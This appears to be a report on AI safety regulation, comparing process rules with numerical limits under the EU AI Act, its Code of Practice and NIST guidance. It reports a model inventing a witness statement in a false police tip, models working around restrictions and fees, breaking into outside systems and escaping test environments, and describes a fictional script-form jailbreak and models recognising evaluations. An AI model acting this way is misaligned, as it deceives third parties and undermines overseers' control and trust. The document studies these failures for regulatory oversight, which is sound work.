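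This duty can apply before any harm occurs, unlike the duty to report serious incidents. If lenders find that the payslip reader now reads only 80 percent of poor printed scans correctly, instead of the declared 90 percent, the provider has good reason to think the system no longer complies. The provider could repair the software, or disable automatic reading of poor scans until the repair is ready. Simply lowering the declared figure would be a weak response unless 80 percent is still an appropriate level of accuracy for credit scoring. After a serious incident, the provider must not disturb the evidence, so the safest first step is often to switch the system off and preserve its logs and software.

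Under Measure 4.2 of the Code, a signatory may proceed with a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or soon will be, the signatory must restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risks again.

The Manage function in the voluntary NIST framework is the closest counterpart to the EU AI Act's rules on monitoring and corrective action. Under Manage 2.4, organisations should have ways to override or deactivate systems whose performance is inconsistent with their intended use, and should assign responsibility for doing so. Under Manage 4.3, they should communicate incidents and errors to those affected, and document how they respond and recover.

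### A corrective-action record

A company needs a record of each correction to show that it acted and that the action worked. The rules described here do not prescribe a single format, and a short record with seven fields is enough for most findings. The example below is for a fictional jailbreak of the chat assistant.

| Field | What it should contain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | What failed, in which version, how severe it is, and when it began and came to light | Film-script prompt from a public forum made version 4.2 write scam messages aimed at elderly people. Succeeded with 60 of 500 test requests (12 percent). Severity 9 of 12, high. First use in logs 3 October 2026; user reported it 12 October |
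| Cause | Why the failure happened and why safeguards missed it | Safety training included few harmful requests in script form; output filter treated scripts as harmless fiction |
| Interim measure | What limited the harm before the repair | From 13 October, input filter blocked close copies of the forum prompt |
| Fix | The lasting change and its version number | Version 4.3, with new training examples and a filter that also checks scripts; released 2 November |
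| Retest result | The same test on the new version, with counts and an interval | 30 October: succeeded with 15 of 500 requests (3.0 percent; 95 percent Wilson interval 1.8 to 4.9). Met the limit set on 20 October, an upper end below 5 percent |
| Owner | One named person with authority to act | Head of safeguards, by name |
| Date closed | When the owner accepted the result, and on what evidence | 2 December, after 30 days of live monitoring without a confirmed recurrence |

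The retest has to be large enough to show an improvement. With a success rate of 12 percent, 20 attempts on the unrepaired version would all fail about 8 percent of the time (0.88^20), so a retest of that size with no successes would be weak evidence. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 12 to 3 percent, the company needs about 130 independent attempts on each version. Because it also wanted the upper end of the interval to be below 5 percent, it made 500 attempts, each at a different harmful request.

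The input filter was off in both tests, so it could not block the prompt and make an unrepaired version look repaired. The company should also test reworded versions of the prompt. It should test harmless requests for film scripts too, because a filter that refused every script would pass the jailbreak retest.

A jailbreak that succeeds 3 percent of the time is still a weakness. Closing the record means the company has accepted the remaining risk, so the owner should state why and reopen the record if the jailbreak reappears.

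### The false tip to Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The model's task was to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic had barred it from logging in, opening accounts, giving personal details, buying anything or making destructive submissions. But the instructions "did not rule out form submissions", according to Anthropic's report, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description of a suspect.

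Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). It took 72 days to detect the tip and another 9 to notify the police. The tip harmed nobody and almost certainly wasn't a serious incident under the AI Act, so none of the fixed reporting deadlines applied.

The police website had marked the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable" and found no sign of a breach of their systems. They said their safeguards had limited the impact but did not make the event less serious, since unsolved cases involve real victims and grieving families.

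Anthropic published its account on 9 October, along with other cases in which its models had exploited basic coding flaws, submitted forms or got around fees and other limits. It said these events had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had disclosed earlier. That is a fair description of the outcome in Philadelphia, but the impact there was minimal because of the police's spam filter.

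Anthropic attributed most of the cases to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping, and said it was changing its training. The Philadelphia tip doesn't fit that explanation well, because no instruction prohibited submitting the form. The model invented a witness statement to complete its task. A clear ban on submitting forms to real websites would address this case more directly than a change in training.

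The Straits Times reports that Anthropic also shut down the testing process responsible and added a validation step for future tests. It turned off internet access for all internal testing until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

Anthropic had been slow to detect problems before. It began reviewing transcripts of its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, five days after the tip, and found incidents dating back to April. In a letter released by Rep. Casar's office, members of Congress criticised that gap of roughly three months and noted that the review began two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The tip came from a different kind of test and remained undiscovered for another two months.

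Random sampling would have been little help in finding failures this rare. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts to find its four cybersecurity incidents, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Even if each incident had left ten transcripts, a random sample of 5,000 would have had about a 0.04 percent chance of including one. A company also needs automatic alerts for specific actions, such as submitting a form to an outside website. Such an alert could have notified someone of the Philadelphia tip the same day.

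Before restoring internet access, Anthropic could test its monitoring by planting form submissions in test runs on copies of real websites. If the monitoring caught all 60 independent submissions in a test, Anthropic could say with 95 percent confidence that it catches at least 95 percent of submissions like them. Anthropic should also record how long each alert took to reach a person.

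## Why regulators prescribe a process and not a number

Most numbers in EU and US AI rules concern coverage, deadlines and records, not how safe a system must be. The table compares some of these numbers, mainly from the Code of Practice by Samwald and colleagues, with the decisions left to the company.

| Subject | What the rules fix | What the company decides |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Over 10^25 training operations in the EU; over 10^26 in California, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Nothing |
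| Time for evaluations | At least 20 business days for most systemic risks (a suggestion) | Which results would be too dangerous |
| Samples for the AI Office | At least five from each relevant evaluation | How many failures it can accept |
| Review of the Safety and Security Framework | At least every 12 months | Where to set its risk limits |
| Serious incidents | First report within 2 to 15 days | Whether the model is still safe enough to sell |
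| Records | 5 years for incidents, 10 for model documentation | How much detail is adequate |

An official can check the entries in the middle column using dates, counts or accounts, but has to judge whether the company's reasoning was sound to check those in the right-hand column.

### How companies set their own limits under the Code

Measure 4.1 of the Code requires a signatory to define risk tiers based mainly on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. Tiers are compulsory for the four risks that every signatory must assess, such as large-scale cyberattacks. For other risks, a signatory can use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

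The company also outlines the safeguards it would need at each tier and estimates when one of its models will pass the highest tier reached so far. It must justify the tiers and explain how they keep the risk acceptable.

Suppose a company tests its models on 200 hacking tasks. A model that completes fewer than 20 percent is in tier 1, one that completes 20 to 50 percent is in tier 2, and one that completes more is in tier 3. Tier 2 requires filters and closer monitoring, and the company will not release a tier 3 model until it has stronger safeguards. A competitor could start tier 3 at 80 percent, or use easier tasks. Both companies would have measurable tiers and could comply if they persuaded the AI Office that their choices were appropriate.

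Under Measure 4.2, a company may proceed only if it finds the risk acceptable, so the company that set the limit also decides whether its model has crossed it.

The risk estimate can be much vaguer than the tiers. Measure 3.4 requires an estimate of the probability and severity of harm, but accepts a label such as "moderate" or a pair such as "unlikely" and "high impact". A company could report that its model completes 31 percent of the hacking tasks and then call a major attack "unlikely" without giving a probability.

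Calling a disaster "unlikely" without giving a probability leaves the overall risk unclear. If ten companies with independent risks each use the word, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is about 10 percent when each means a 1 percent annual chance, and about 65 percent when each means 10 percent.

The AI Office can object to tiers that are not "appropriate", which the Code's glossary defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. A company can show that its tiers are appropriate by following best practice, which the glossary defines as what providers of these models accept as best. The industry's own practices therefore help set the standard the Office holds it to. This could raise standards if other companies follow a careful one, but not if they all test too little. For model evaluations, the Code requires the state of the art, which it defines as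 going beyond best practice.

### How the documents came to leave the numbers out

The AI Act leaves the measurement of accuracy and robustness largely to others. Article 15(2) requires the European Commission to "encourage, as appropriate" the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, but sets no deadline for producing a benchmark.

Oliver, Peukert and colleagues deliberately left key performance indicators (KPIs), which are figures for judging whether a company is keeping a commitment, out of the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025). They strengthened the reporting commitments instead and told readers not to expect KPIs in the final Code, which has none.

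The draft's principles suggest several reasons for this decision, though the draft doesn't explain it directly. Oliver and colleagues wanted measures that companies could not easily circumvent, and thought that avoiding "unnecessary use of proxy terms or metrics" would help. They also wanted the AI Office to be able to update the text quickly, and companies to be able to use less burdensome methods that were at least as safe.

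NIST reached a similar position in its plans for a standard on testing AI. In its outline, NIST cited the rapid pace of AI development and the "extent of flux" in testing methods as reasons not to recommend specific ones. TechNet (2025), a lobby group for technology executives, welcomed this approach and preferred it to "mandating prescriptive TEVV methods". (TEVV stands for testing, evaluation, verification and validation.)

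In August 2026, NIST published AI 200-2, a draft framework that helps organisations design their own evaluations, and took comments on it until 6 October. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) explains that requirements and methods vary widely between fields. The framework has four stages, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). In the resulting assessment, a system goes through a series of events that produce data on the qualities the organisation wants to measure. A hospital and a bank could both follow the framework and share no measurements.

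### Testing the reasons

Cary Coglianese and David Lazer developed the standard theory of such rules in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003). A regulator can require a particular technology, such as a filter on every chimney. It can limit the result, such as the amount of smoke. Or it can require each company to analyse its own risks and plan how to control them. Coglianese and Lazer call this third approach management-based regulation and give food safety as an example.

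In their view, limiting the result works best when the regulator can measure it. When the regulator can't, requiring a technology makes sense if companies are similar enough for one solution to suit them all. Management-based rules suit cases where results are hard to measure and companies differ. AI now fits this description, but if measurement improves, the same theory will support numerical limits.

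One reason not to set a numerical limit is that harm depends on use. A detailed explanation of how a virus spreads helps a vaccine researcher but could also help an attacker, and the same general-purpose model may serve both. This is a good argument against a single limit for all AI systems but a much weaker one against limits for particular products. Systems that read payslips for lenders all do roughly the same job, so a standard could reasonably set a minimum accuracy for them.

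Companies also measure safety in different ways. A law that capped the attack success rate at 1 percent would mean little unless it also specified the attack budget, the grader and the method of counting. NIST wrote in January 2026, when it announced its draft guidance on benchmarks, that consistent evaluation practices "are only beginning to emerge". But legislators could define the test together with the limit. Companies may take a long time to agree on a test themselves, because they have little reason to agree on one that no rule requires.

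Safety tests also become outdated, as OpenAI's older ones did, and European standards bodies are too slow to replace a legal test every few months. The EU accepts this problem in its computing threshold, which the Commission can amend as technology changes. If that threshold becomes outdated, the wrong models fall under the stricter duties, but an outdated safety limit would let a company present a dangerous model as officially safe.

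Companies can also game a fixed target. Suppose the law limits failures on 1,000 published prompts to 1 percent, and a model fails on 30 of them. The company could train it to refuse those 30 and report a rate of zero, while the model still fails on about 3 percent of new prompts. A regulator can make this harder by keeping the prompts secret and changing them. If the law lets the company choose the test instead, the company can choose an easy one.

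Finally, regulators know less than companies do. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on California's SB 53, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write that acting too early could entrench bad policy, while acting too late could leave society exposed to serious risks. The California law therefore relies on companies, which have much of the expertise, to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. Ziosi was also a vice-chair of one of the groups that drafted the EU Code.

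This lack of knowledge also makes it harder to supervise a process, because officials who can't tell what jailbreak rate is tolerable will struggle to judge a company's reasons for accepting a particular rate. Before the AI Office's enforcement powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández of Agence Europe. The Commission has appointed a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, whose work includes evaluation methods (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026).

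Some evidence from other fields suggests that management-based rules work. Lori Bennear found in 2007 that factories reduced their toxic releases more in US states that required pollution-prevention planning than elsewhere. But Bennear could show this only because federal law made factories report their releases in pounds. AI regulators have no comparable figure for checking whether their own rules work.

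These reasons justify avoiding a general limit for now, but they don't justify letting every company design its own measurements indefinitely.

### The case against process rules

Critics of process rules mainly object that companies assess their own models. A developer chooses the tests, sets the tiers, decides on the safety margin and interprets the results, and it could lose customers if it delays release. It can reach a convenient answer without lying, by making several defensible choices that all favour release.

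Uuk summarises an open letter to the European Council in which three civil society organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, make the related complaint that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and evaluation results, and the Commission to use all its powers where necessary, including fines and removal from the market.

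The Code provides some protection against biased self-assessment. It normally requires independent evaluators, and the AI Office can test models itself. According to Mätzler, the Office has also launched a whistleblower tool and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing. These checks are useful only if the Office has enough skilled people to repeat important tests, so the letter's request for more capacity is reasonable.

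Process rules also leave the public with little to compare. Full Model Reports are confidential, and two companies can mean different things by "tier 2". A hospital choosing between their models would learn very little from knowing that both are in tier 2. Publishing the tests and scores behind the tiers would help, although companies would have to withhold details that attackers could use.

"Appropriate" is also harder to enforce than a number. If the law set a limit of 1 percent and the AI Office measured 3 percent, the company could dispute the test but would have little other defence. Without a limit, the Office has to show that the company's whole approach was inadequate, and the company can bring experts to argue that it was reasonable. A company with a large legal budget can make such a case slow and expensive.

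A company can also produce good paperwork without becoming safer. BP's oil-spill plan for the Gulf of Mexico listed walruses among the animals to protect, although none live there. Regulators had approved the plan before the Deepwater Horizon disaster in 2010. An AI company could copy an old risk assessment into a new Model Report. An inspector should therefore look for decisions the assessment changed, such as a delayed release or an extra safeguard.

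Industry critics object that the process is already too demanding. Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025, and its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, complained that it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo also thinks the EU asks too much of high-risk systems. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) describes the changes in the Digital Omnibus as "more cosmetic than real" and argues that Brussels has mainly gained time.

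Kaplan's point about uncertainty has some merit, since a company can't be sure that the AI Office will accept its tiers. A numerical limit would give companies more certainty but less freedom, and TechNet's comments suggest that parts of the industry don't even want prescribed test methods. Exempting small companies or low-risk models from some of the paperwork, as the Code already does to some extent, would reduce the burden without making the remaining duties vaguer.

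### Why aircraft and cars have numerical limits

Aviation has one of the best-known numerical safety targets. European rules require that a failure that would destroy an aircraft be "extremely improbable", which the regulator interprets in its guidance as a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour.

The guidance derives the figure from experience. Serious accidents once occurred about once per million flight hours, and roughly a tenth of them resulted from failures of the aircraft's systems. That gives one such accident per 10 million hours. Assuming that an aircraft has about 100 possible failures of this kind, each can have a probability of at most:

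(1 / 1,000,000) × (1 / 10) × (1 / 100) = 1 / 1,000,000,000

No company could show by testing alone that the failure rate is below one in a billion per flight hour. Even with no failures, it would need about 3 billion flight hours to show this with 95 percent confidence. Engineers instead calculate the probability from the failure rates of parts. If two independent pumps each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that both fail in that hour is 1 in 10 billion.

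This calculation doesn't work for software, the part of an aircraft that most resembles an AI model, because two copies of the same program contain the same mistakes. Aviation authorities therefore accept a process standard, DO-178C, which has 71 objectives for the most critical programs and 26 for those whose failure would have only minor effects. The objectives include reviews and testing, but none of them is a maximum failure probability.

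Setting a tolerable failure rate is even harder for AI, since jailbreakers deliberately look for failures. AI developers also lack a long record of disasters from which to calculate such a rate.

Vehicle emissions are easier to limit. A diesel car approved under the EU's Euro 6 rules may emit up to 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre in the official laboratory test. Instruments can measure the gas, a kilometre is the same for every manufacturer, and the rules prescribe how to drive the car during the test.

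The limit did not prevent cheating. In 2015, US authorities revealed that Volkswagen had installed software that recognised official tests and fully activated the emission controls only during those tests. On the road, some of its cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit. The EU later introduced road tests with portable instruments. It initially allowed new models to emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit in these tests, or 168 milligrams per kilometre. An AI model that recognises evaluations creates a similar problem, and the closest equivalent of a road test is sampling live conversations.

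Numerical limits therefore seem to suit everyday harms better than catastrophic ones. A regulator could define a harmful reply, count such replies in real traffic and repeat the count the following year, but it can't do the same for attacks with biological weapons. Yet the Code concentrates on catastrophic risks and requires figures on everyday harms only where the company identifies them as systemic risks.

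### Between a free choice and a fixed limit

A regulator could prescribe a test without a pass mark. For chat assistants, it could specify the type of prompts, the number of attempts, the grading rule and the confidence interval. It could keep the prompts secret but require every company to publish its result. Publication without a common method is not enough, as the unreliable ratios published under New York City's Local Law 144 show. After two or three years, the regulator would know what the best companies could achieve and could base a limit on much better evidence. The main danger is that companies would focus on the official test and neglect other failures, so they would still need to do their own testing.

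Regulators could also reserve numerical limits for a few severe harms. The EU's ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images is a step in this direction, although it sets no number. An average across attacks would be a poor basis for such a limit because it can hide one attack that always works.

A better limit would apply to each known attack separately. A company with 50 known attacks would need about 150,000 attempts without a success to show with 95 percent confidence that each attack succeeds less than once in 1,000 attempts. This is feasible with automated testing if the grader is reliable. The limit would not cover undiscovered attacks, so the company would still have to search for them.

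The Code's exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models, in Appendix 2.2, uses a relative standard instead. The company runs the same tests on its new model and a reference model. This gives it a definite comparison to make, without anyone having to decide how much risk is acceptable in absolute terms.

The weakness is that any mistake made in assessing the old model carries over to the new one. US medical device rules have the same problem, because they let many manufacturers obtain clearance by showing that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. In 2011, the Institute of Medicine criticised this system because regulators had never properly assessed the safety of many of the older devices.

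Small increases can also add up. Suppose the original reference model completes 20 percent of a set of hacking tasks, and each of the next five models completes 2 percentage points more than the one before. A company that compares each model only with its predecessor could call every increase minor, even though the last model completes 30 percent. The Code requires a safety margin in these comparisons, but it does not clearly prevent a company from changing its reference model with each release. The AI Office should also ask for a comparison with the original model.

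### How regulators have judged the process so far

The first enforcement of the EU rules has concerned companies' practices, not whether they exceeded a failure rate. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement focuses on model and infrastructure security*, the AI Office's requests cover protection against model theft, access for outside evaluators, companies' responses to those evaluators' recommendations, and monitoring after release. The security questions include whether models run in environments they can't escape (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

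The Office does not have to rely on the answers. Since 10 August 2026, detailed rules have governed how the Commission obtains access to a model, appoints independent experts and conducts proceedings that may lead to a fine. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* notes that the rules also let companies respond to preliminary findings.

The hardest cases so far involve the OpenAI and Anthropic models that broke into outside systems during tests. On 11 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told the companies to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could restrict or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). On 9 October, the Scientific Panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents, according to the European Commission.

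Constantin reports, citing Euronews, that both companies had voluntarily provided documents about the incidents, but the AI Office considered the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. A company therefore can't assume that filling in its forms and cooperating is enough.

By early December, the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open that month or in January, according to a Bloomberg report described in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only requested information and was assessing the replies.

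The possible case against the companies shows an advantage of process rules. Before the incidents, hardly anyone would have thought to limit the number of escapes from a test environment, but the Commission can still ask whether the companies foresaw the risk, checked that the environment was closed and watched what their models were doing. Anthropic's faulty set-up and slow detection would be relevant to all three questions.

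The dispute over the Act's research exemption could still block the case, although people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. A numerical limit would not have solved this problem, because it would also apply only to activities the law covers.

State law has a similar gap. California's SB 53 did not cover OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, before signing this narrower law. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, considers that a mistake.
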